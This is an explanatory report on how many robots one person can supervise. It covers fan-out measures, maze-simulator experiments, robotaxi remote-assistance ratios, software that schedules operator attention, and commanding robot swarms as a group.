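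Operators can also start to approve proposals as a formality. Dunlap tested four, six and eight combat aircraft and limited the final design to four. In one experiment, operators got so used to good proposals that they accepted bad ones, and at higher levels of automation the aircraft destroyed more things that were not targets. Cummings and colleagues also describe the American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, whose crews had about 15 seconds to veto an attack. The batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft and killed three people. The displays were confusing and often wrong, and the crews lacked training. A system like this needs very little of an operator's time, so it would have a high fan-out even if it made fatal mistakes.

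Supervising many machines also requires surroundings that rarely disrupt them. A Tomahawk missile flies one way at high speed, with little time or fuel for any change beyond a new target, whereas a robot in a cluttered building can get stuck at any doorway. Operators of combat aircraft also performed worse when events came faster. Operators supervising more than one ScanEagle, a small military drone, had trouble when two errors occurred at once. Some concentrated on one error and missed others, and aircraft entered airspace that had not yet been cleared for them.

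One person can also supervise more robots when the robots can wait safely for help. Unlike an aircraft, a robotaxi that needs advice can often stop safely at the side of the road, so a company can let one person cover many cars even if some occasionally have to wait.

### Robotaxis and delivery drones

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the most detailed public figures for a large fleet. As of 17 February 2026, the company had about 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. A car's software sends an assistant a question when it needs information, and it can use or reject the answer. The assistants don't continuously watch any vehicle.

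The 70 people do different kinds of work. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half are in Arizona and Michigan and the rest are in the Philippines. The American group includes a specially trained team that handles collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that only this team can move a stopped vehicle. Someone dealing with a crash may be busy with one car for a long time, while a colleague handles brief requests from many.

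At the Chinese company Pony.ai, each remote assistant monitors up to 20 vehicles. Watching 20 cars is a different job from answering questions from 43, as at Waymo, so the ratios don't show that Waymo's cars are twice as capable. A company could raise its ratio just by no longer requiring assistants to watch the cars.

Remote staff at other companies also do different work. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, summarizes seven companies' answers to questions about their remote staff. Tesla's staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, so Tesla's ratio of cars to staff would also depend on how often they do this.

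The number of drones one person supervises in the US also depends on the waivers that civil rules require. A waiver for 20 aircraft would show that a regulator accepted a company's safety case for that number, but the pilot might be able to handle 30, or might struggle with 15 on a bad day. ASSURE (2021), a research report for the US aviation regulator on one person supervising several drones, found major gaps in the existing research. Its own experiments covered both loosely coupled tasks, in which the drones work largely separately, and tightly coupled ones. In Chandarana and colleagues' study, ten pilots each supervised 12 simulated delivery drones.

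### Why vehicles per person is not fan-out

Fan-out for robotaxis depends on how long a car drives before it needs help and how long the help takes. The 43-to-1 ratio doesn't measure either. It also counts every car Waymo owns, including those that are charging, being cleaned or parked.

Waymo's other figures allow a rough correction, though the calculation is this report's, not the company's. Its cars drive over four million miles a week. If they average 15 miles per hour, about 1,600 are on the road at any moment, or 23 per assistant. A faster average speed would mean fewer cars on the road and a lower ratio.

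Suppose each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. The table shows two fleets with the same 1,600 cars and 70 assistants.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Driving time between requests | 2 hours | 15 minutes |
| Average number of assistants busy | 7 | 52 |
| Share of assistants' time spent helping | 9% | 74% |
| Fan-out from the basic formula | 241 | 31 |

Both fleets have 23 cars on the road per assistant, but Fleet A's fan-out is almost eight times Fleet B's. Fleet A could manage with far fewer people, while Fleet B has little spare capacity for an hour with unusually many requests. The fleets differ only in how often their cars request help, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their staff intervene.

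The public figures do give an upper limit on how much help the cars get. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 106 seconds for each of 400,000 rides, including time the assistants spend waiting for requests. So if the cars get help promptly, an average car on the road takes at most 1/23 of one person's attention, which means fan-out is at least 23 and could be much higher.

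A company also has good reasons to employ more people than average demand requires. If a power cut disabled traffic lights across a city, hundreds of cars could need help within minutes. A cautious company that staffs for such an event would have a ratio that looks worse than that of a company that lets its cars wait. The ratio also excludes tow crews, who do part of the work.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether the help was correct. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. If assistants answer faster but less carefully, each can cover more cars, so the ratio improves even as such mistakes become more likely.

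## What else must be measured to explain how a team performs?

Two teams with the same neglect time and interaction time, and therefore the same fan-out, can get very different amounts of work done. Explaining the difference also requires measuring how well each robot performs with and without the operator's attention, and how well the operator divides that attention among the robots.

Suppose two teams have robots that each need 20 seconds of instruction and can then run alone for 60, so fan-out is 4 for both. The first team's robots keep up nearly full speed until they stop, averaging 90% of full performance while alone and 50% while receiving instructions. The second team's robots slow down steadily and average 60% and 10%. The time-weighted average is (60 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.5) / 80, or 80% of full performance, for the first team and 47.5% for the second. The operators can differ too, since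 one may go straight to a robot that has stopped while another keeps checking robots that are doing fine.

When fan-out is lower than expected, it is also hard to know what to fix. Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues caution in *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction* (2006) that neglect tolerance depends on the task, the robot, the interface and the user together. The measure is useful for assessing overall autonomy, but not for finding out what went wrong.

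### Three classes of measure

Crandall and Cummings wanted a set of measures that included key performance parameters, which describe one part of the team but rise and fall with the team's overall results. They also wanted the measures to show the limits of both the operator and the robots. Finally, the measures had to predict how the team would perform in untested conditions, because a separate user study for every team size, mission and environment would be impossible.

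The measures come from dividing the work into control loops. In one loop, the operator reads a robot's feedback and gives it commands. In another, the robot senses its surroundings and acts on them. With several robots, the operator can attend to only one at a time, so separate measures are needed for how the operator divides attention.

| Class | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction efficiency | The effect of the operator's attention on one robot | Interaction time; average performance during it |
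| Neglect efficiency | The robot's work without attention | Neglect time; average performance during it |
| Attention allocation efficiency | The division of attention among robots | Time taken to choose a robot; share of correct choices; waits due to lost awareness |

Times alone can mislead. An operator may shorten an interaction by rushing and send the robot the wrong way, so the first two classes also include average performance.

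### Reading the measures from a log

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, calculated times from mouse activity and the robots' arrivals at their goals. This invented log for two robots shows how:

| Time (s) | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Operator clicks on robot A |
| 18 | Operator finishes instructing A, which drives off |
| 20 | Operator clicks on robot B |
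| 36 | Operator finishes instructing B, which drives off |
| 48 | A reaches its goal and stops |
| 60 | Operator clicks on A again |

Robot A's interaction time was 18 seconds. Its neglect time, from the end of the interaction until it reached its goal, was 30 seconds, and its wait time was 12 seconds. If the operator had returned 40 seconds after the interaction began, the neglect time would have been 22 seconds and the wait time zero.

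The third class requires a log of what the operator was doing while A waited. Here the operator was not instructing another robot, so the 12 seconds count as a wait due to lost awareness. If the operator had been busy with B until the 59-second mark, most of that wait would have counted as queueing. The log also records the 2 seconds the operator took to switch from A to B.

Judging whether the operator chose the right robot is harder. Crandall and Cummings simulated the mission with different orders of service, looked for the most successful order, and counted how often people's choices matched it. That order is only an estimate of the best one, which may be impossible to know. People's choices matched the estimated order less often as their robot teams grew.

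### What the maze study revealed

Crandall and Cummings ran their object-fetching study in a simulator called RESCU. Each session lasted eight minutes, in a maze the operator had not seen before. When a robot reached an object, the operator had to find a named city on a map of the United States before the robot could pick it up. The map task stood in for identifying something in a camera picture. Each person did six sessions, which gave 17 or 18 sessions for each team size.

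The first three measurements in the table are averages in seconds. The other columns are calculated from them.

| Robots | IT | NT | WT | Operator busy | NT/IT + 1 | NT/(IT + WT) + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2 | 22.3 | 8.7 | 74% | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 16.9 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 84% | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 15.8 | 44.7 | 45.0 | 90% | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 15.7 | 52.2 | 67.6 | 93% | 4.3 | 1.6 |

Operators supervising eight robots had clearly reached a limit, since they had almost no spare time and each robot spent half its time waiting. But operators with only two robots were also busy 74% of the time, partly because they kept adjusting the robots' goals and routes when they had little else to do.

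That habit also affected neglect time, which more than doubled between the smallest and largest teams even though the robots were the same. People with two robots often cut a neglect period short by stepping in, while people with eight usually let a robot finish and sent it deeper into the maze, so each trip took longer. Measured neglect time therefore depends partly on the operator's habits.

With eight robots, neglect time was close to the time a robot took to reach its goal. Crandall and Cummings concluded that the robots were limited mainly by needing a person to give them each new goal. They also identified the time people took to find cities as a key performance parameter. People who found cities faster tended to score higher, with a correlation of about −0.72 between search time and score.

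The score alone would have hidden some of the differences between small and large teams. Teams of two robots collected just under eight objects on average, and teams of six and eight collected only about three more. The larger teams fetched more objects from deep inside the maze, but each object earned one point regardless of distance. Larger teams also left more robots behind. This happened when people misjudged how fast the robots moved or how long a city search would take, or sent too many robots in near the end.

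### Predicting one team size from another

Teams of four to six had done best, but the basic formula gave an estimate close to that only with data from the larger teams. The version with wait time gave nearly the same estimate with data from every team size. Crandall and Cummings take this as a sign that predictions need measures from all three classes. But that estimate was less than half the right number, partly because the formula counts time in the queue twice.

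A third method, the earlier calculation by Crandall and colleagues, combines times with average performance. It predicted a best team size of three robots from the data for teams of two, four or eight, and five from the data for teams of six.

Crandall and Cummings then built a simulation that used the full spread of the data instead of averages. They used sessions at one team size to model how robots behaved with and without attention, how long people took to choose a robot and which one they chose. They ran the simulated mission 10,000 times for each prediction. The predictions followed the real trends but slightly underestimated the number of objects collected and overestimated the number of robots lost. They got worse as the difference between the measured and predicted team sizes grew, and those based on two robots were the least accurate. People make different choices with two robots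 than with eight, so data from a small team don't show how someone would manage a large one. A designer who can test only one team size should choose one near the size they plan to use.

### Testing a redesign before building it

The maze study suggested that help with the city search and robots that choose their own goals might improve performance. Crandall and Cummings (2008) tested both in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* with 64 people, 16 for each of four versions of RESCU. In one version, software highlighted two candidate cities, and one of them was correct 70–75% of the time. In another, a robot that sat idle at its goal for 15 seconds picked a new goal itself, and robots headed for the exit in the last 45 seconds unless the operator intervened. The third version had both features, and the fourth had neither.

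The researchers built their model from the version with neither feature and changed only the part that each improvement would affect. For the city search, they substituted shorter search times from a different study. For the robots, they replaced idle periods with the behaviour of robots that had just received a goal. The model predicted these increases in score:

| Robots | Search aid | Robots choose goals | Both |
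|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 4% | 16% |
| 4 | 21% | 10% | 33% |
| 6 | 16% | 18% | 41% |
| 8 | 26% | 23% | 59% |

Letting an idle robot choose its own goal adds little when there are only two robots, because the operator usually gets to it soon anyway. With six or eight, both features help, and using them together helps more than the sum of their separate effects.

Most predictions of objects collected and robots lost fell within the 95% confidence intervals of the real results. This is encouraging, but small groups produce wide intervals, which make the test easier to pass. Only the version with both features collected significantly more objects than the original, and no version differed significantly in robots lost. The researchers had also scaled the predictions to correct the model's known errors for the original version.

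The model predicted that two-robot teams would lose slightly fewer robots when the robots could leave by themselves, but the teams lost more. The increase may be due to chance. Crandall and Cummings suggest that people may have put too much trust in the robots' ability to get out in time, and the model had no measure of trust.

### Choosing from a long list

Steinfeld and colleagues offer a much broader list. They group measures by task (navigation, perception, management, manipulation and social interaction) and then by whether they describe the robot, the operator or the whole system. Fan-out is one of the management measures. Another is intervention response time, the delay between a robot's problem and the operator's help, which they divide into four parts:

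- delivering the robot's request
- noticing it
- understanding the situation and planning
- carrying out the plan

This division helps with diagnosis because each part has a different remedy. A slow radio link delays the request, while a cluttered display makes the operator slower to notice it. The same paper lists factors that can distort the results, such as communication lag and the time a robot spends computing a new path. An experimenter who overlooks that computing time could blame the operator for it.

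Pina, Donmez and Cummings (2008), in *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications*, object that this list has no measures of how well people work with one another or robots with one another. As a rule of thumb, they recommend at least one measure from each of five classes, which are mission effectiveness, the automation's behaviour, the human's behaviour, the mental and physical states behind that behaviour, and collaboration. They also reviewed their own laboratory's experiments and admitted that they had neglected attention allocation, although it was central to their research, and had collected too many overlapping measures.

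Measuring everything makes it more likely that a study will find an effect that isn't there. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the chance of this is 5% with one measure, 14% with three independent measures, and 40% with ten.

Donmez, Pina and Cummings, in *Evaluation Criteria for Human-Automation Performance Metrics* (2008), therefore propose five criteria for choosing:

- the time, money and test setting available
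- how much the measure explains, including the causes of other results
- whether it really captures what it is supposed to capture
- whether the experiment can detect a difference with it
- whether collecting it disturbs the person or the task

In their view, the most important measures are those that bear directly on the study's main question. They also warn against relying on mission effectiveness alone, because operators can score well with a bad design by working around its faults, which they may not manage under harder conditions.

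In *Metric Selection for Evaluating Human Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (2010), Donmez and Cummings turned the criteria into a calculation. The user weights each benefit and cost, scores each measure on them, and subtracts total cost from total benefit. Thirty-one human-factors practitioners tried two versions while choosing workload measures for an imaginary drone experiment. Both versions mostly recommended the measures the practitioners had already picked, as expected, since the practitioners supplied the weights and scores. The criteria may be more useful as a checklist, since six of the 16 people allowed to choose several measures gave a wrong answer about how adding measures affects the risk of false positives.

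### Ratings, probes and eye tracking

A log records what operators do but not how hard they find the work, what they know or where they look. Researchers measure these in other ways, each with its own drawbacks.

Workload ratings are easy to collect and don't interrupt the task. The best-known questionnaire, NASA-TLX, has separate scales for mental demand, physical demand, effort and other factors. Ratings can show that an operator who still performs well has little spare capacity. But some people report their peak workload and others their average, and people who answer after the task may not remember accurately. A secondary task, such as answering chat messages, measures spare attention more directly but can take attention away from the robots.

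Awareness probes test what the operator knows. The experimenter stops the simulation at random moments, blanks the screens and asks questions, such as which robots have stopped. The answers can show why a robot waited, but the interruptions may alter the interaction and wait times, which the experimenter also wants to measure. Operators can rate their own awareness without being interrupted, but they can't report a stopped robot they haven't noticed.

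Eye tracking continuously records where the operator looks. In the invented log above, it could show whether the operator was watching robot B or looking away from the screen during the 24 seconds without a click. The data are noisy and take a lot of work to analyse, and a head-mounted tracker can be uncomfortable. People also don't always think about what they are looking at. Pina and colleagues recommend eye tracking for research, alongside other measures.

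### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a company designs a team of four robots for an interaction time of 20 seconds and a neglect time of 60 seconds. Allowing for ordinary queues, it expects an average of 2.4 robots to be running, but only 1.6 are. The figures here are new calculations that use the earlier queueing model for waiting robots and add a delay before the operator notices that a robot has stopped.

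In the company's log, interaction time is 20 seconds, neglect time is 60 seconds and wait time is 71 seconds. The first two match the design, so neither the controls nor the robots' autonomy explains the shortfall.

Wait time must also be measured. Each of the four robots gets 20 seconds of help, works alone for 60 seconds and waits for 71, so a full cycle takes 151 seconds. The operator spends 80 of those seconds helping robots and is therefore busy only 53% of the time. If the operator noticed every stop at once, each robot would wait about 21 seconds per cycle, so queueing can't account for the other 50. The company should redesign the part of the display that shows the operator which robot has stopped.

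We can also use the model to compare remedies. In this team, the operator takes an average of 60 seconds to notice a stopped robot. An alarm that cut this to 5 seconds would raise the number of robots running from 1.6 to 2.3. Halving the interaction time would raise it only to 1.8. Doubling the neglect time would also raise it to 2.3, because robots would stop less often, but an alarm is probably much cheaper than a better robot.

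Two other teams of four could have the same output for different reasons:

| Team | IT (s) | NT (s) | WT (s) | Operator busy | Robots running | Redesign first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, described above | 20 | 60 | 71 | 53% | 1.6 | Alerts |
| B | 35 | 60 | 55 | 93% | 1.6 | Controls |
| C | 20 | 35 | 31 | 93% | 1.6 | Robot autonomy |

Team B also has long waits, but its operator is busy almost all the time, so an alarm would only draw attention to robots the operator has no time to help. Halving the interaction time would raise the number of robots running to 2.6, a far larger gain than in team A.

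Team C's short neglect time may not be due to its robots, so the company should also check how the neglect periods ended. If most ended with a robot stopping, the company should improve the robots. If most ended with the operator interrupting a robot that was still working, the robots may already be good enough, and the company should find out why the operator interrupts them.

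## How do operators choose which robot to attend to, and can software choose better?

Operators with many robots often attend to the wrong ones, but software that chose for them has seldom improved results. In 2011, a computer model estimated that people with eight robots lost nearly three points per session through poor choices. People who followed the model's choices scored no higher, partly because they needed longer to understand a robot they hadn't chosen themselves. Software did better in an experiment where it learned each operator's preferences.

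### Rotation, free choice or ranking

The simplest method is a fixed rotation. The operator has nothing to decide and can't forget a robot, but a robot that stops just after its turn has to wait until the operator has visited all the others. With ten robots and 20-second visits, that wait is three minutes.

A timetable works better if the operator knows in advance where the robots will need help. Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, consider self-driving cars that need a remote driver at every traffic circle. A planner can space the cars so that no two are in traffic circles at the same time. If the cars take different routes, finding the tightest spacing is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently, though a computer can check all the possibilities for about five cars. The timetable also fails if traffic delays one car and speeds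 up another. The operator then has to send the cars one at a time, unless they can pull over and wait.

An operator who chooses freely can go straight to a robot in trouble and use knowledge that no sensor provides. But the operator has to notice the trouble first, and looking over a larger fleet takes longer.

Software can look for the robots that need help and rank them by need, but the robot in greatest need may be one the operator can't help. If the screen shows only the most urgent alarm, a robot that is beyond rescue will keep the other robots' alarms from appearing. In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues therefore gave operators a "Dead" button that removed such a robot from the queue. Nickerson and Skiena make a similar suggestion for cheap robots searching rubble: the operator may do best to ignore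 stuck robots and help those making the most progress.

### What overloaded operators do

In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment with four simulated aircraft, all 12 people coped when unexpected events left them time to recover. In the busier sessions, some overloaded operators temporarily ignored one or more aircraft to concentrate on the rest, while the others tried to serve all four and missed most of their deadlines. Ignoring some aircraft worked better. One person who handled two at a time missed three targets, while another who tried to handle all four missed six and sent two aircraft home too late to save the mission. This evidence is only suggestive because the experiment had so few people.

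Operators don't always realise that they have too many robots. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) analysed the choices of 16 people in the RESCU maze simulator. People with eight robots could have scored higher by leaving two parked outside, but only three did. On average, people sent more than six robots into the maze in the first minute. In the last minute, operators had to send robots out carrying nothing, and they didn't get to every robot in time.

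### Computing a better order

To estimate how much these choices lowered operators' scores, Crandall and colleagues used the same kind of simulation that Crandall and Cummings had built from session logs to test redesigns. They changed only which robot the operator picked, then estimated what the same people would have scored.

The researchers divided the eight-minute mission into single minutes and put every robot into one of five states, such as needing a goal or needing a new route. Robots making good progress always ranked last. The other four states could be ranked in 24 ways each minute, giving 24⁸, or about 110 billion, possible schedules. They searched these with a genetic algorithm, which began with 35 schedules, kept the best two in each round, and produced the rest by altering and combining schedules, favouring those with high scores. The best schedule it found may not be the best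 possible.

In the last three minutes, this schedule gave low priority to sending robots into the maze. From the second minute to the fifth, it ranked work that only a person could do, such as setting goals and identifying objects, above adjusting routes. It also gave priority to route changes in the first minute, which the researchers could not explain.

The model predicted that, with eight robots, the schedule would bring in more than one extra object per session and cut the number of lost robots by more than half, raising the score by nearly three points. This is a large difference, since people with eight robots had collected only about 11 objects in an earlier study with the same simulator. But the prediction assumed that people would work as fast on robots the software chose as on robots they chose themselves.

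### When people followed the computed order

Crandall and colleagues tested this with 12 new people, who each supervised eight robots in three modes. In manual mode, they clicked on whichever robot they wanted. In guided mode, the software highlighted the robots it recommended. In automatic mode, the software chose a robot when they clicked "Next", though they could reject its choice.

| Mode | Choices that matched the schedule | Average interaction, compared with manual |
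|---|---|---|
| Manual | about 50% | – |
| Guided | about 60% | 0.6 s longer |
| Automatic | over 95% | 1.6 s longer |

Random choices would have matched about 30% of the time. Average scores were lowest in automatic mode, but the differences between modes were not statistically significant. The study had only 12 participants, so it could have missed a modest gain, but it showed no sign of the predicted three-point gain.

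The longer interactions explain much of the shortfall. People who hadn't chosen a robot sometimes had to work out why it needed attention. When the researchers put the observed interaction times into the model, its predictions matched the results. Olsen and Goodrich had warned in 2003 that automatic selection might make it harder for operators to recover a robot's context, and this experiment supports that concern.

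Small changes to the system could also throw off the model's predictions. Between the two studies, a computer upgrade made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, and the average time people took to find a city on the map fell from 20 seconds to 15. This change made the original predictions badly wrong, though the recommended schedule was still the best the model could find. Real systems change in small ways like this all the time, which is one reason Crandall and colleagues concluded that operators should treat such models as guidance rather than orders.

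Eight of the 12 participants liked guided mode best, and eight liked automatic mode least, even though participants rated its workload the lowest. Three-quarters did not consider the recommendations ideal or important, but several said the highlighting drew their attention to robots they might have missed.

### Longest wait or quickest repair?

If robots can detect their own faults and ask for help, the operator no longer has to search for the faults. The requests form a queue, and somebody has to decide the order in which to handle them. Two common rules are first-in-first-out, which serves the robot that has waited longest, and shortest-job-first, which serves the robot with the quickest repair.

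Suppose three robots have stopped. The figures in this example are new calculations.

| Robot | Already waiting (s) | Repair time (s) | Restarts after, longest wait first (s) | Restarts after, quickest repair first (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 80 | 30 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Total | | | 230 | 130 |

The operator works for 90 seconds either way. From now on, the team loses 230 seconds of running time if the operator serves the longest-waiting robot first, but only 130 if the operator serves the quickest repair first. This is because repairing A first leaves B and C idle for a minute, while repairing C first keeps A and B waiting only ten seconds.

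The quickest-repair rule can also fail badly. Suppose four robots each run for 30 seconds after a 10-second repair, while a fifth runs for ten minutes after a 60-second repair. One of the four stops just as the operator finishes repairing another, so an operator following the rule never reaches the fifth robot, and three robots are running at any moment.

Under the longest-wait rule, the operator does repair the fifth robot. This reduces the other four robots' combined running time by 180 seconds but adds 600 seconds for the fifth, and the average number of running robots rises to about 3.6. A better rule would compare the running time gained per second of attention, which is 10 seconds for the fifth robot and 3 for the others.

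### Queues with human operators

Lewis and colleagues tested these rules in two experiments with simulated rescue robots. The main task was to find victims through the robots' cameras, and the second was to free robots that had failed.

In the first experiment, 30 people each supervised six robots. All the failures were equally hard to repair, so the order in which people repaired them should not have mattered. Without alarms, failed robots waited a total of 1,210 seconds before the operator selected them. A panel showing every alarm reduced this to 933 seconds. Showing one alarm at a time, in order of arrival, reduced it only to 1,120 seconds, not a clear improvement. People found about the same number of victims in all three conditions.

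The second experiment used eight robots and four kinds of failure, including frozen cameras and delayed controls. A pretest with ten people had shown which kinds took longest to repair. Another 30 people saw either a panel of all the alarms or a single alarm chosen by one of the two rules.

| Average per session | All alarms | Longest wait only | Quickest repair only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures resolved | 17.8 | 15.7 | 17.0 |
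| Victims missed after appearing on camera | 15 | 11 | 13 |
| Victims marked wrongly | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Operators resolved more failures when alarms directed them to the quickest repair than when alarms directed them to the robot that had waited longest. Queueing theory predicts this, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Quickest-repair alarms did no better than letting operators choose from all the alarms.

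Two papers draw different conclusions from this experiment. *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) concludes that software can schedule an operator's attention effectively, because the quickest-repair queue roughly matched the best result on every measure except missed victims. A later analysis, *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, treats the same result as a disappointment, because a rule that maximises the number of completed repairs should have beaten free choice unless people were already following it. Lewis and colleagues suspect that people lose efficiency when they can't choose when to switch and to which robot, and they argue that good advice can fail because people have trouble following it in the form they receive it.

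The two readings are compatible. The software removed the work of choosing, but the operator had to spend some of the saved time getting to know the next robot, so the software's advantage was too small to show up in the results.

### When alarms miss failures

An alarm system also has to detect failures. In *Attention allocation for human multi-robot control*, Chien, Lin and colleagues (2018) gave each of 48 people six robots and either the full alarm panel or the quickest-repair queue. The system reported 90% of failures to half of the participants and only 50% to the other half.

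People with the full panel resolved fewer failures when the system missed half of them, while people with the quickest-repair queue resolved about the same number either way. This is weak evidence for the queue, because each group had only 12 people, the effect on panel users was borderline, and people with the queue made little use of it. They mostly selected robots through the camera pictures, however reliable the alarms were, so missing alarms affected them less.

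Panel users relied on the alarms when they were good, but with poor alarms they turned to the cameras and marked a larger share of the victims who came into view. A reliable alarm can therefore draw attention away from the main job, much as the scheduling recommendations did in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment.

### Learning from the operator's own choices

In *Scaled Autonomy* (2019), Swamy, Reddy and colleagues reasoned that a person can choose sensibly among a few robots, so software could learn from those choices and apply what it learned to a larger fleet. In this way they tried to avoid imposing an outside schedule.

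In their method, a person first drove a single robot, which learned to imitate them. Next, the person supervised four robots and took control of whichever one they wanted, while a neural network learned to score each robot based on its situation. Finally, the person supervised 12 robots, and the software switched the person at regular intervals to the robot with the highest score.

The network learned from relative preferences. It treated the probability of choosing a robot as e raised to that robot's score, divided by the sum of e raised to each robot's score. With scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the operator would choose the first robot about 61% of the time, the second 22%, and each of the others 8%. A simpler method that labeled every unchosen robot as needing no help would mislabel any robot the operator wanted to help but passed over for one in worse trouble.

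The researchers tested both methods on a simulated operator whose true preferences they knew. With 12 robots, the relative method picked the operator's preferred robot 79% of the time, compared with 32% for the simpler method.

Twelve people then used the relative method to guide robots around hazards in the video game Doom. Their teams did significantly better when the software chose which robot to attend to. In a pilot test, people found highlighted suggestions confusing and preferred automatic switching, while most of Crandall and colleagues' participants wanted the opposite.

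The task may explain the difference. The method described each robot with only four numbers, for its position, direction and health, so the operator had little context to recover. People choosing for themselves also had to watch 12 robots without alarms. In a much smaller demonstration with real robots, one of the researchers trained the software by choosing between two robots, then supervised three.

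Software that copies an operator's preferences also copies their mistakes. Operators may also choose differently when they supervise a large fleet, as Crandall and Cummings found when they compared teams of two and eight robots. Swamy and colleagues left the effect of fleet size on operators' choices to future work.

### Using each intervention to teach the fleet

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) added a reason to help a robot besides getting it moving again. Helping one robot can reduce the help that all of them need later, because they all run the same control program, which learns from every human intervention.

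The software gives each robot a priority score and sends any free supervisor to the highest-scoring robot that no one is helping. The supervisor stays for a minimum time to prevent constant switching. The researchers' own scoring rule gives top priority to robots that can't continue, then to those least certain what to do, then to those most likely to get stuck. At first, though, it leaves stuck robots where they are, because robots that have learned little will soon get stuck again and the supervisors' time is better spent demonstrating the task to the others.

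To compare rules, Hoque and colleagues defined the return on human effort:

return = (supervisors / robots) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

In simulations with 100 robots and ten supervisors, their rule achieved a return up to 8.8 times higher than the alternatives. The advantage was smaller when robots had to turn a cube in a mechanical hand, possibly because rescuing stuck robots gave them more chances to drop the cube.

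These supervisors were computer programs. The model assumed that they always knew what every robot was doing and could switch without delay, so it left out the difficulty of switching between robots that had spoiled automatic selection in the earlier experiments. With four real robot arms and two people, the rule still did best, but only by a small margin. Hoque and colleagues suggest that uncertainty was a poor sign here that a robot needed help. When several moves are equally good, different people demonstrate different ones, which makes the robot uncertain.

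### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems use software to detect trouble, but many leave part of the choice to people. *Genie Centurion* (2025) uses a learned "Task Sentinel" to check whether each step of a robot's task has succeeded. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervised 12 real robots. One walked among the robots, reset their workspaces and signalled when a robot needed help, and the other took control remotely. A predictive model could also trigger a takeover request.

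After retraining, HELP's robots succeeded in 80–95% of attempts on four tasks and worked 1.7 to 4.2 times as fast as before. These gains come from the whole system, so we can't tell from them whether the model or the person on the floor chose better. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, also includes a comparison method in which a person monitors the robots and decides when to take over.

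*Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) drops Fleet-DAgger's assumption that all helpers are alike. Its software assigns failures according to people's skills and workload. A remote operator, for example, can't move a cable off the floor. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) instead trains the robot to time its requests. In simulations and real-world user studies, robots explored better and sent fewer alerts, and operators had less work. The paper leaves the case of several robots competing for one person to future work.

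Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) studied that kind of competition among software agents in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*. An agent that lacks information can search for it, ask the person, or continue with other parts of its task. They proved that no ranking based on each agent's own situation alone always gives the best order. This result also casts doubt on the separate scores that Scaled Autonomy and Fleet-DAgger give each robot.

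A new example shows why. Suppose a person answers one question per minute. Agent X has two minutes of other work left, and each minute it waits after that carries a penalty of 3. Agent Y is already stuck, and each minute it waits carries a penalty of 1. The person should answer Y first, because X can wait a minute without penalty. Now add a second agent just like X. If the person still answers Y first, one of the X agents gets its answer a minute late, for a penalty of 3. If the person answers both X agents first, Y waits two extra minutes, for a penalty of 2. The person should therefore now answer Y last, although nothing about Y has changed.

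Wang and colleagues instead calculate how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the method's average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum and 18–31% below that of three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that every answer is correct and takes the same time, whichever task the person was thinking about before. Crandall's and Lewis's experiments suggest that switching between tasks would reduce that gain with real people.

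## What changes when robots are commanded as a group?

Sending one command to a whole group takes about the same effort whether the group has ten robots or a hundred. In field trials in 2021, one person sent out more than 100 vehicles in one shift this way, though some were simulated. The limit now depends on how many robots need individual help and how much of the coordination between robots the operator has to do by hand, rather than on the total number of robots.

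### Three ways effort can grow

The basic fan-out equation assumes robots are independent and the operator serves them one at a time. In *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015) treat this as one of three cases. They use notation from computer science, in which O(n) means effort grows in proportion to the number of robots, n.

- O(1): one command covers every robot. The operator draws a region on a map, and the robots divide up the search and avoid collisions by themselves.
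- O(n): each robot needs its own commands, as when several robots search separate areas. Fan-out belongs here.
- O(>n): the operator has to coordinate the robots with one another, as when they push a box together. Each new robot needs its own commands and also has to stay in step with the others.

The table shows the difference for an invented task. A command takes 20 seconds, and coordinating each pair of robots by hand takes another 5 seconds.

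| Robots | One command for all (s) | Separate commands (s) | Coordination by hand (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 45 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 110 |
| 8 | 20 | 160 | 300 |
| 16 | 20 | 320 | 920 |

Going from 4 robots to 16 multiplies the operator's work by four if the operator commands each robot separately, and by more than eight if the operator coordinates them by hand. If one command goes to all the robots, the work stays the same, so fan-out may not plateau for some tasks. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments*, an online study of large swarms of simple robots, found tasks where adding robots kept helping, even though the robots had no autonomy.

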